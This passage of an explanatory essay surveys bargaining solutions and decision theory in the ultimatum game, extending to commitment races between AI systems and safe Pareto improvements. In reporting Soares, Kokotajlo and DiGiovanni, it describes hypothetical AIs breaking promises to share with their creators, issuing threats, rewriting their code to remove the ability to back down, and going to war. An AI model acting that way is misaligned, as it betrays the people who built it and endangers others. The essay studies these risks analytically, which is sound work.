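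Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, reach a different rule from different conditions. Each player has a maximum, which is the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. The rule gives both players the same fraction of their maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, explains that both rules are efficient, symmetric and unaffected by changes of scale. Among rules with these properties, only Nash's satisfies independence, and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies *monotonicity*, which roughly means that a player never loses when its options improve.

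The Nash solution violates monotonicity, even though that condition sounds hard to reject. Suppose two players can choose (7.5, 7.5), (10, 0), (0, 10) or a lottery between these. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select (7.5, 7.5). If the option (10, 7) is added, the second player can have at least as much as before, whatever the first player gets. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), and the second player's payoff falls from 7.5 to 7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player about 7.7.

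The Shapley value, which Yudkowsky mentions as a possible source of the fair share, divides money instead of utility and works for any number of players. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the amount the group can obtain. A player's Shapley value is its average over all orders. For player i among n players, this is

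φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and v(S) is what that group can obtain by itself. No other rule hands out all the money, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives the same shares whether we consider two projects separately or together.

All three rules give each player $5 in the $10 game if both value money linearly and they can divide it however they like, including giving one of them nothing. The Nash solution maximizes (10 − s) × s, which is largest at an offer of s = 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get, which is $10 for both, so each gets $5. For the Shapley value, neither player can get anything alone, so whoever arrives second adds $10. Each player is second in half of the possible orders,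 so each averages $5.

Even this agreement depends on who counts as a player. If the Responder were a couple who both had to accept, all three people would be equally necessary. Each would have a Shapley value of $3.33, so the couple would get $6.67 between them.

### When the Responder values extra money less

Now suppose the Proposer still values money linearly, but the Responder's utility is the square root of the money it gets. The Responder would then be just as happy with $2.50 for certain as with a coin toss for $10 or nothing.

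The Nash solution maximizes (10 − s) × √s. Setting the derivative to zero gives 10 − s = 2s, so the offer is $3.33. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the maximum utilities are 10 and √10. The two fractions are equal when

(10 − s) / 10 = √(s / 10),

which gives an offer of $3.82, with each player at about 62% of its maximum. Equal shares of the money, and the Shapley value calculated in money, are still $5.

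Both utility-based rules give this Responder less because it is more reluctant to risk getting nothing. This may correctly predict how bargaining would go, but the Responder could reasonably ask why disliking risk should cost it $1.67, and there is no answer to that in the axioms.

The two rules also respond differently to small changes in the game. Suppose we again require each player to get at least $1. The Nash solution stays at $3.33, because the requirement removes only extreme splits, which Nash's rule didn't select. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises to exactly $4, because the maximum utilities fall to 9 and 3, and each player gets two thirds of its maximum. Nash defends ignoring the extreme splits by arguing that two people who agree on a bargain should also be willing to agree not to pursue the others. A critic can reply that the extreme splits give players bargaining power, which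 they would give up only in return for something.

Two careful agents can therefore disagree about what split is fair without either having made a mistake. If the Proposer offers $3.33 on Nash's grounds, and the Responder considers $5 fair and follows the acceptance curve, about a quarter of their deals will fail.

They also have a motive to disagree. Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating over a $5 million saving with a company 2,000 times larger. When two views of fairness give different results, Nalebuff observes, each side picks the one that favors it. Nalebuff adds that the same problem arises when choosing between Nash's axioms and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In the example above, the Proposer would argue for Nash's solution and the Responder for equal money. Further work on the axioms has added candidate solutions instead of eliminating them. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives*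 (2025) relaxes Nash's third condition and obtains a whole class of solutions, with Nash's at one extreme.

### Choosing before you know your role

Perhaps the fair split could come from LDT itself. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* asks what you should commit to before you know whether you will be the Proposer or the Responder. Two players who both plan to offer almost nothing as Proposer and demand almost everything as Responder get nothing, while two who plan on half in either role make a deal.

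But so does someone who plans to offer $2 as the Proposer and accept $2 or more as the Responder. If money has linear value, every agreed split is worth $5 on average, as it was for the two copies of a program that had to play both roles, so the argument doesn't favor an even split.

This changes if money has diminishing returns, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If both players have square-root utility, a deal at s is worth ½√s + ½√(10 − s) to someone equally likely to have either role. This is 2.24 for an even split and 2.00 for a $1 offer. The $1 offer is therefore worth the same as a certain $4, which is a dollar less than each player gets from an even split. The even split is best whenever both players have the same utility function and it has diminishing returns.

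If only the Responder has square-root utility, the problem of scale returns. Someone who might turn out to be either player has to decide how many units of the Proposer's utility one unit of the Responder's is worth. Call this number k. The best offer is k²/4, which is $1 if k is 2, $4 if k is 4, and $9 if k is 6. More generally, to maximize average utility from behind a "veil of ignorance", where you forget who you are, you need a probability of being each person and a scale for each person's utility (Garrabrant 2022, *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*).

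A utilitarian behind the veil maximizes average utility, while an egalitarian maximizes the utility of whoever ends up worst off. Garrabrant also proves that if some outcome benefits everyone, there is always a scale on which both would choose the Nash solution. In the example, that scale is k ≈ 3.65. The average is then highest at an offer of $3.33, where both players get 6.67 units, so no other offer would be better for the worse-off player. This makes Nash's rule an attractive default when there is no independent way to compare utilities. But it isn't independent evidence for $3.33, because Garrabrant's proof obtains the scale from the Nash solution.

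The conclusion also depends on how the person behind the veil handles uncertainty. Stefánsson (2019) notes that the economist John Harsanyi used the veil to defend utilitarianism, the philosopher John Rawls used it to give absolute priority to the worst off, and the philosopher Lara Buchak used it to defend a position in between. Stefánsson argues that someone who dislikes not knowing the probabilities would instead arrive at a form of egalitarianism. If both players value money linearly, every deal is equally good by Harsanyi's reasoning, but $5 is best by Rawls's.

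*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* raises the objection that Garrabrant's idea may not suit designing agents, because an agent knows its role and so may have no reason to think this way. Being updateless gives an agent a reason only if it once considered both roles possible, which a program written to be a Responder never did.

Supposing that a single algorithm controls both players doesn't explain the fair split either. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* asks what that algorithm's utility function would be. If it prefers the Responder to have 80% of the money, it will choose that split. A commenter on Garrabrant's post suspects that the veil seems neutral only because people fill in what they can't know with assumptions that feel natural to them.

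### The ROSE value

Another weakness of the Nash solution is that it rewards threats. Suppose both players value money linearly, and the Responder acquires a device that will cost the Proposer $6 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution now maximizes (10 − s + 6) × s, so the offer s rises from $5 to $8. Anyone who expects to bargain by this rule therefore has a reason to acquire such a device.

Treutlein recommends looking at work on this problem from 2022 by Diffractor, a LessWrong contributor. Diffractor's proposal is the *ROSE value*, which is short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two players who can pay each other, it is the average result of two imaginary games. In each game, one player moves first, knowing that the other will simply choose its best reply. The first player offers the other just slightly more than that reply would earn, in return for doing whatever maximizes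 their total. The first player keeps the rest, and picks its own move to make the rest as large as possible. If T is the largest total, and E₁ and E₂ are the most that each player can extract by going first, player 1's ROSE value is

(T + E₁ − E₂) / 2.

In the $10 game with offers from $1 to $9, the two imaginary games have the same results as games between an LDT player and a CDT player, so whoever goes first gets $9. Each player's ROSE value is therefore $5.

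This calculation treats the Responder's policies as its moves. If its only moves were "accept" and "refuse", regardless of the offer, the most it could extract by going first would be $1. The ROSE values would then be $9 for the Proposer and $1 for the Responder, as in the textbook solution. A reader of the proposal noticed that, similarly, a baker who has already baked some bread and can only sell it or throw it away would get one cent from the buyer. Whoever describes the game therefore has to decide in advance whether refusing a low price is a legitimate move, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

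The ROSE value removes the reward for simple threats. Suppose one player gets a button that destroys some of the other player's money, whatever else they do. The button reduces the total and the other player's payoff from their best reply by the same amount. The first player can extract the difference between the two, which stays the same. Making the no-deal outcome worse also has no effect, unless it increases the most a player could demand. The Responder in the example could demand at most $10 with or without its device, so it still gets $5.

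Diffractor calls the value threat-resistant rather than threat-proof because a player can still profit from a threat that spoils every reply except surrender. That profit depends on how much the player would gain if the other surrendered, not on how much harm it threatens, so players have less reason to invent more destructive weapons.

When utilities are not measured in money, Diffractor converts them into an imaginary currency, using the rate at which the players could trade utility at a given outcome. An outcome qualifies if the calculation in that currency gives the same outcome. For the Responder with square-root utility, the outcome that qualifies is $4.44, a fourth candidate.

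| Rule | Offer if both value money linearly | Offer if the Responder has square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $5 | $3.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $5 | $3.82 |
| ROSE | $5 | $4.44 |
| Equal money, or Shapley value in money | $5 | $5 |

In some bargaining problems, several outcomes qualify, and the players would have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor proves that ROSE is the only rule that meets certain conditions in games where one player can only pay the other, but has no equally convincing proof for two-player games in general. Diffractor also has no argument from more basic assumptions about how agents behave that they would arrive at the ROSE value. The $5 in the ordinary game comes from giving each player an equal chance of going first, and a player who thinks it actually goes first would not accept equal chances.

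### Splits that stand out

Players might also agree on a split just because it stands out. A *Schelling point*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an outcome that people choose because they expect others to expect it. If you had to meet a friend in a city without arranging a place, you would go somewhere obvious, even if it was not an especially good place to meet.

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* falls back on this idea when readers question its argument. Its author expects other people to choose an even split, and treats being happy to choose it as evidence that others will too. Treutlein reasons similarly about agents who can't communicate. An agent's choice of bargaining solution is evidence about what others choose only if the solution is simple enough for them to find. Solutions economists have already derived from plausible axioms are good candidates, and Treutlein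 suggests the Nash solution in particular.

With a square-root Responder, these two lines of thought lead to different offers. Half of the money stands out to someone looking at ten one-dollar bills, but someone who has studied bargaining theory would notice $3.33, which isn't possible if offers have to be in whole dollars.

An LDT agent needs its fair point to match the other player's, and salience can produce that match without any proof that the split is right. But this works only between agents with enough in common to find the same things obvious.

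A society might instead settle on whichever norm is easiest to maintain. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) models this by assuming that people may be able to impose outcomes that break a norm, but that doing so is costly. Depending on the technology the model assumes, the easiest norm to maintain can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else. In the example with a square-root Responder, one society might therefore find it easiest to maintain a norm of $3.33, and another a norm of $5.

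### Does LDT make agents generous?

Soares argues that LDT agents cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma because doing so gets them more of what they want, and that people who expect them to share out of goodwill misunderstand this. An LDT agent defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate anyway. It also takes both of Newcomb's boxes if someone fills them without predicting anything.

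Soares mainly addresses the hope that an AI that wants nothing but paperclips would leave its human creators a share of the universe. If they have already released it, nothing they did depended on whether it would share, so it keeps everything. If they can still decide whether to release it, they have something to offer, but their decision has to depend on whether this particular AI would keep its promise to share. If they look at its code, guess that there is a 50% chance it would, and release it, they would have released a treacherous AI just as readily, so the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. Soares thinks that people who understood an AI well enough to make such a bargain could probably build one that wanted to help them in the first place. Aliens who cared about humans might pay the AI to spare something of them, but that would be due to the aliens' compassion, not the AI's decision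 theory.

The Responder's claim to part of the $10 likewise depends on its power to refuse. If it could not refuse, the Proposer could obtain the whole $10 alone, so the Responder's Shapley value would be zero. Its ROSE value would also be zero. An LDT Proposer that cares only about money would then keep all of it, unless someone else's behavior depended on its sharing.

Even when the Responder is powerless, two people with diminishing returns from money would still prefer an even split if they did not yet know which of them would divide it. An updateless Proposer might honor that preference after learning its role, if it had once thought it could be the Responder and expected the other player to do the same for it. But a Proposer that always knew its role has no such reason, and would share only if it cared about the Responder or about fairness itself.

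## Can committing early, or refusing to update, settle who gets more?

LDT does not tell a player to take only its fair share. If a Proposer can get a Responder to accept $1, LDT gives it no reason to offer more, whichever fairness formula it knows. One way to get the Responder to accept is to commit to the $1 offer before the Responder has chosen a policy.

LDT grew out of thinking about commitments. Yudkowsky first described timeless decision theory in 2009, starting from the idea that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would do so if it expected to face problems like Parfit's Hitchhiker. An agent that follows timeless decision theory pays the driver anyway, so it has no need to rewrite itself. This suggests reading LDT as the rule "do what you would have committed to".

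When both players follow this rule, the Proposer insists on offering $1, the Responder insists on getting $9, and both get nothing. Either commitment would have worked if the other player had chosen a policy afterward.

### Two drivers who both move first

A player effectively commits first if the other player takes its policy as given. Timing doesn't determine which player this is, because each may predict the other before either acts. There is no logical order either, because "the Proposer's program offers $1" and "the Responder's program refuses $1" are both facts about fixed pieces of mathematics, and neither becomes true before the other. Yudkowsky concluded in 2009 that if both players want to move "logically first", probably neither does.

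The problem is older than LDT. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) discusses a rule for games in which both players choose at once. Under this rule, each player picks the strategy that would do best if the opponent had foreseen it and chosen the best reply. In Chicken, a driver who follows the rule goes straight, since an opponent who foresaw that would swerve, so two drivers who both follow it crash.

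Gibbard calls this rule silly and contrasts it with the standard requirement of game theory:

- **Standard requirement:** once your opponent has chosen the best reply to your strategy, you could not gain by switching to another strategy while that reply stays the same.
- **Silly requirement:** you could not gain by switching to another strategy even if your opponent then switched to the best reply to the new one.

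In the $10 game, the Proposer's best reply to a Responder who accepts nothing below t is to offer t. Given that offer, no other minimum would get the Responder more than t, so all nine minimums meet the standard requirement. Only a minimum of $9 meets the silly requirement for the Responder, and only an offer of $1 meets it for the Proposer, and these two choices are incompatible.

Gibbard says the mistake comes from confusing two kinds of "if". A driver who believes both drivers are rational may reasonably think "if I am going to go straight, the other driver expects it". It doesn't follow that if the driver *were* to go straight, the other would have expected it. Similarly, suppose you are reliable at arithmetic and have won prizes of $58 and $67, which you can collect only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. If you are going to mark $130, $130 is probably correct. But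 it would be wishful thinking to mark $130 because it is more than $125.

A defender of LDT can answer that a predictor differs from a sum, because if the predictor runs your decision procedure, its expectation depends on the procedure's output. This is a good answer for Newcomb's problem, and for a Responder facing a CDT Proposer. But the silly rule also assumes that the other player will adapt to its prediction, and a second player who follows the same rule doesn't adapt.

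### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes what happens when such players can choose how early to commit. It concerns agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat they know about unless their reputation is at stake. Among such agents, whoever commits first can control what the others do.

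Here too, "first" means earlier in an agent's own reasoning, not earlier in time. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and at any point it gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore get ahead by committing before it has thought much about its opponent. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players would both gain by continuing but each has a reason to stop just before the other does. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing sooner.

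Hasty commitments can go wrong even if they are purely defensive. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they meet years later, they go to war. In the $10 game with a square-root Responder, the Nash solution is an offer of $3.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is an offer of $3.82. If the Proposer had committed to offering no more than $3.33 and the Responder to accepting no less than $3.82, the Responder would reject the offer and they would lose the whole $10, although their limits differ by only 49 cents.

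Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious. Damaging fights are fairly rare among humans, but humans also find it hard to make commitments they can't break. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. A program that can alter its own code could make such a threat and remove its own ability to back down.

### When does it pay to insist on $9?

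Suppose the Proposer is sure it can get $5 by proposing an even split. Instead, it could commit to offering $1. If it thinks the Responder will yield with probability p, it expects 9p, so it gains by insisting if

9p > 5, or p > 5/9.

That is about 56%. The Responder can reason the same way about refusing everything below $9. If each thinks there is a 60% chance the other will yield, each expects $5.40 from insisting, so both insist and get nothing.

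The threshold is higher for smaller demands: 5/8 for $8, 5/7 for $7 and 5/6 for $6. These are the acceptance probabilities on Yudkowsky's curve with an exponent of 1, so a Proposer gains nothing on average by insisting on more than $5 against a Responder who follows the curve. But the Proposer commits based on what it believes about the Responder, and if it commits early, it may not yet know about the curve.

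Insisting can look attractive even to a player who expects many opponents to insist too. Suppose every player is either stubborn and insists on $9 of the $10, or flexible. Two flexible players split the money evenly, a flexible player accepts $1 from a stubborn one, and two stubborn players get nothing. If a fraction r of opponents are stubborn, a stubborn player averages 9(1 − r) dollars and a flexible one averages 5(1 − r) + r. Stubborn players earn more until r reaches 4/5, where both kinds average $1.80 and 64% of games end with both players getting nothing.

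### Is there any need to hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that the players have no reason to rush. An agent must commit before it reads the other side's commitment, but it can delay reading for as long as it likes and use that time to think carefully about what to demand. The other side can do the same.

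The post adds a penalty for demands that overlap. In the $10 game, each player leaves the other whatever its own claim does not cover, minus 50 cents for every dollar by which its own payoff falls short of that claim. If both claim $5.10, each gets $4.70. If both claim $6, each gets $2, the same as with Yudkowsky's lists of deals at the rate in his example. If both claim more than about $6.67, they get nothing. The penalty therefore keeps losses small when the claims overlap slightly, but does little to limit them when the overlap is large.

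Three days after claiming that the solution would probably work, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that plans to resist all ultimatums might make an exception for anyone who issued one without knowing about the exception. It might do so because the exception can't have encouraged people who didn't know about it. But if agents make this exception, others gain by issuing ultimatums before thinking about how anyone will respond, and the race to commit first begins again.

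A commenter replied, much as Yudkowsky advises about the device that accepts only $9, that refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to issue it, even if the agent that issued it has since turned itself into something that can't reconsider. If many rocks that seem natural turn out to be former bargainers, others will become suspicious of all rocks, and the disguise will stop working. The author found this plausible but was not sure that a simple agent's decision would depend on a refusal the agent could not predict.

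### The updateless reply

Another reply is that an updateless agent never has to commit in advance. When it bargains, it can work out what a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, and do that. Yudkowsky argues that such an agent should not fear information. He reasons that it responds to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted, so learning something cannot make it abandon a good policy.

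But the past self may have missed something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent that has never thought of a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. Their example is a game of Chicken between a driver, Alice, and a predictor. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy and chooses its best reply, so if she plans to go straight whatever happens, it swerves.

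Suppose there is also a probability p that the predictor is "crazy" and always goes straight. If Alice's policy is always to go straight, her expected payoff is −10p. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor goes straight, she gets −1, because a normal predictor foresees this and also goes straight. She should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice had never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to go straight, sees the predictor go straight too, and only then realizes that it might be crazy. A *closed-minded* updateless agent keeps to its plan and may crash. An *open-minded* one asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If Alice is open-minded and decides the probability should have been one half, going straight is worth −5 and swerving −1,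 so she swerves. She has corrected her starting assumptions without updating on seeing the predictor go straight.

A normal predictor that foresees this will go straight on purpose, to make Alice think of crazy predictors. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that was best by its corrected starting assumptions. They prefer that it follow the policy, because an agent that never lets anyone exploit its open-mindedness will crash into predictors that really are crazy.

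An LDT Responder that planned to hold out for $9 might receive an offer of $1 and realize for the first time that some Proposers always offer $1. If it should have expected a fraction p of Proposers to do this, holding out was worth $9(1 − p) on average. Being willing to accept $1 was worth $1, because Proposers who adapt would have offered $1 too. So an open-minded Responder accepts only if p is above 8/9. The method doesn't determine p, and Macé and colleagues leave open how agents should choose their starting probabilities.

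### Two agents that both refuse to adapt

Open-mindedness prevents bad commitments caused by an agent overlooking something, such as another reasonable formula for fairness. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues that such oversights are not the main problem. When two updateless agents bargain, each avoids basing its demand on the other's because that would weaken its position. They are then playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each goes straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and they need not start with the same probabilities. In the $10 game, if two updateless players each start out believing there is a 60% chance that the other will yield, both insist on $9, however carefully they have considered their options.

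Abram Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) describes the meeting of two updateless agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each agent wants to understand how the other will respond to every policy it could choose, but also wants to choose first. These aims conflict because choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action, and the agent has less time to do it. Agents that learn from experience can notice which equilibrium others tend to play. An updateless agent gives up some of that advantage to keep its bargaining position.

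An updateless agent coordinates well with itself because all its possible future selves refer back to the same starting point. Demski compares this to stepping behind a veil of ignorance. Two separate agents can't be sure they have stepped behind the same veil, because the facts they would need to check are among those they have agreed to ignore.

An agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the other player can influence it. Otherwise, the agent has to decide before learning anything, and may decide badly. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent need not fear information. The agent can know the other player's demand, but it still has to settle whether its own demand should depend on that knowledge, and its starting probabilities determine the answer.

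An agent that adapts to the other player avoids conflict but encourages that player to demand more. It can protect its share by refusing to adapt, but then it risks getting nothing. Which policy does better in the long run depends on the players it meets. An agent that insists on $9 gets it only when the other player gives in, whereas one that always adapts gets something in every game but may get only $1.

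### The millionth digit of pi

An updateless agent also has to decide how far back its starting point should be. This is fairly clear for a coin toss, because there was a time before the toss, but much less clear for mathematical facts, which were always true. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) shows how much this choice matters.

Suppose you care only about making paperclips. A trustworthy being called Omega tells you that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it to be odd. You check and get the same answer. Because the digit is odd, Omega has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has put you in control. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put an agent in control that cares only about staples.

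The staple maximizer now asks you to hand over control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would have agreed to a deal in which whichever of you got control would give it to the other. The value of that deal depends on what you treat as known:

| What you treat as known | Expected paperclips without the deal | Expected paperclips with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| The digit is odd | 10¹⁰ | 0 |
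| The digit is as likely to be even as odd | 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

You should keep control if you use what you know, but if you set that knowledge aside, you should give control away and get no paperclips. Giving it away looks better from any standpoint that gave an even digit a chance of more than about one in ten billion, so you don't have to go back to complete ignorance.

The case for handing over control is that you would have wanted to be an agent that does. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 follow-up, restates the problem as a version of counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. You have to choose a decision algorithm before you have enough computing power to find the digit. If you think both outcomes are equally likely at that point, you will want an algorithm that pays later, even when it has a proof that it is on the losing side. A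 commenter on Dai's post compares this to a bet that pays $10,000 if the digit is even and costs $100 if it is odd. An agent that would take this bet when it thinks both outcomes are equally likely should also write the algorithm that pays.

Another commenter took the opposite side, arguing that agents who want to coordinate should use all the knowledge they share. You and the staple maximizer can both calculate the digit, so you both know that the universe with 10²⁰ paperclips is mathematically impossible and that the staple maximizer has nothing to offer you. With a coin, the other outcome really could have happened. The commenter changed their mind several times and ended up unsure of the right answer, and Dai was equally unsure.

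Dai also asks where an agent should stop if it does ignore the digit. Someone could propose the deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi was odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Updateless decision theory does not specify which mathematical facts to ignore.

The same question arises in the $10 game, because a Proposer's program is also a fixed piece of mathematics. Suppose a Responder calculates that the program will offer $1 whatever the Responder's policy. If it uses this fact, it accepts. If it chooses as it would have before the calculation, when it considered such programs rare, it refuses and gets nothing. Two LDT players could agree on every principle of the theory and still differ over how much of each other's code to treat as known.

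### Three routes to agreement

Better technology might get around these difficulties. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni assumes that two AI systems, Alice and Bob, can make fully credible commitments and have no private information to bluff about. Each eventually commits to a program that bargains for it and can respond to the other's program. Before that, they can make partial commitments, think, develop new abilities, and choose what to learn about each other. DiGiovanni counts adopting an updateless decision theory as a commitment.

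Alice may even want to cut off her own sources of information for a while. If Bob knows that she can't see his commitments, he can't influence her by making one. But Bob can use the same tactic against her.

In an August 2026 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni considers three ways Alice and Bob might make sure their demands are compatible.

Bob may not gain by reading Alice's program on a trusted server before choosing his own, because Alice can include a clause that demands more from anyone who has looked. A player who looks is probably planning to adapt. Suppose her program claims $9 of the $10 if Bob looks. He then gets $1. If he claims $5 without looking, he gets $5, or nothing if the claims clash, so he does better on average as long as the chance of a clash is below 80%. Alice can also do this without a special clause, by watching the server and locking in a high demand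 once Bob has looked.

An updateless Bob could look and then act as if he hadn't. This would protect him only if Alice believed he would do so, and it would leave him as likely to clash with her as if he had never looked.

Bob could choose his program without looking at Alice's, but have it back down if their demands clash. Like other programs that simply concede, this one gives Alice a reason to demand more. If it claims $6 but settles for $2 in a clash, a program that detects this will claim $8.

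If Alice and Bob share a decision procedure, each can treat its own choice as settling the other's, without any communication. DiGiovanni had already argued that following the same decision theory is not enough, since agents can apply it differently. The new essay adds that even agents who reason identically may have different evidence when they commit. It also suggests that rational agents may fall into several clusters, and that only agents in the same cluster can predict each other well by examining their own thinking.

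DiGiovanni argues only that none of the three routes guarantees agreement, not that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is rational. If Bob cares a great deal about avoiding conflict, he will look at Alice's program and accept a bad deal. Conflict becomes likely when both sides have little to lose from it or strongly expect the other to yield.

### Bargaining without equilibrium

Game theorists usually predict that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium, which in the $10 game would mean one of the nine deals. DiGiovanni drops this assumption. In an equilibrium, each player's policy is the best reply to what the other actually does, so the players need accurate expectations of each other. But here they have a reason to commit before their expectations become accurate, because a player who learns enough to reach an equilibrium may reach one that is bad for it.

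According to well-known arguments, players can reach an equilibrium by learning. DiGiovanni replies that Alice's evidence about Bob comes from earlier situations, which probably involved lower stakes and more outside enforcement. Bob has also been revising his views about how others think, so it is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from his past behavior.

Another argument is that Alice can work out what Bob will do by putting herself in his position. This works only if Bob has just one rational choice. The economist David Pearce pointed out in 1984 that game theorists had assumed this without deriving it from the players' rationality. Gibbard similarly asks why the correct theory of rationality should not allow several choices. If it does, Alice may know Bob's situation and that he is rational, and still not know what he will do.

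Reading each other's code does not guarantee accurate predictions either. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls each jump onto one foot, one trying to match the other's foot and the other trying to avoid a match. Suppose both robots can see each other's programs and neither can choose at random. They can't both predict each other in time, because then one would always match and the other would always avoid a match. At least one must fail to predict the other, even though it has all the information it needs. This failure is not inevitable in the $10 game, where both players can predict each other correctly if they make a deal.

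DiGiovanni therefore recommends treating each player as making its own decision under uncertainty, and asking which beliefs it could plausibly have about the other. On this view, reasonable players can end up with nothing in the $10 game. Outcomes are also harder to predict, because they depend mostly on the players' beliefs, and nobody has good evidence about what advanced AI systems will believe about each other.

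### Will capable reasoners converge?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. His method of refusing unfair terms at random makes an excessive demand unprofitable, however early a player commits to it. He expects a correct general theory to have the same property, so that nobody could gain by being first or by being more sophisticated than the other player. If two highly intelligent agents understand each other and still lose everything, he suspects they have missed something. The same suspicion about mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma led to timeless decision theory.

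The suspicion helped in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but that game has one obvious outcome for both players to aim at. In the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky's method can enforce any of the nine deals, and it deters only players who take it into account before they commit.

Kokotajlo has since offered more practical reasons for optimism. Agents that give in to every threat are unlikely to stay that way, because they can foresee that others will exploit them. They may also inherit defenses from evolution, culture or training. As more agents resist, threats become less profitable. In the earlier calculation, insisting on $9 earns less on average than a certain $5 once more than four in nine opponents refuse to yield. Agents could also wait to consider what particular opponents might demand until they have a better general theory of bargaining. Kokotajlo expects advanced AI systems to handle these problems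 better than humans do, but still considers the risk high enough to make it a priority.

Greater intelligence may help less in bargaining than one would expect. A system that improves at Go becomes more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Bargaining resembles both cases. More capable players can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a larger share, and it is not obvious which effect is stronger.

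Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He does not know how to generalize Yudkowsky's answer for the ultimatum game into a decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic difficulty with no known solution, and described his answer as a list of properties a solution should have, not a derivation of one. Even if all capable agents had those properties, they would agree only that nobody should profit from committing early. They could still lose deals by disagreeing about what is fair.

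## Can the damage from failed bargaining be limited without agreeing on fairness?

Players who cannot agree on what is fair may still make disagreement less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to bargain for them.

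In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a negotiator, who can demand the desert or hold back. If both negotiators demand it, the countries go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, that negotiator's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1. The countries trust their negotiators' judgment, but even brilliant negotiators may both choose to demand the desert.

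The countries can protect themselves by changing the negotiators' instructions. Neither side raises an army, but each negotiator must treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The negotiators face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume they make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, no war follows, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Each country gives this instruction only if the other does too, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. In another version, the two sides simulate a war and honor the result.

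The improvement is safe because, unlike an ordinary deal, it doesn't depend on the countries' estimates of how likely a clash is. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that even players who can make binding joint commitments may find no deal they both like, because they disagree about what would happen without one. In the $10 game, no split satisfies two players who each expect $5.40 from insisting on $9. But both can gain from an agreement that leaves their demands unchanged and only makes a clash less damaging.

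Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024), in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, identify two gaps in this approach. One is that players may have several safe improvements to choose from, so they have to bargain over which to use. In the $10 game, they could replace a refusal with $5 each, or with $8 for one and $2 for the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could accept whichever improvement the other side demands. A Responder who did this would get more than nothing after a clash, but perhaps only $1.

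The other gap is that an agent may have no incentive to adopt a safe improvement, even though everyone gains if everyone adopts the same one. It might worry that its willingness to soften a clash would encourage the other side to demand more.

### Renegotiation programs

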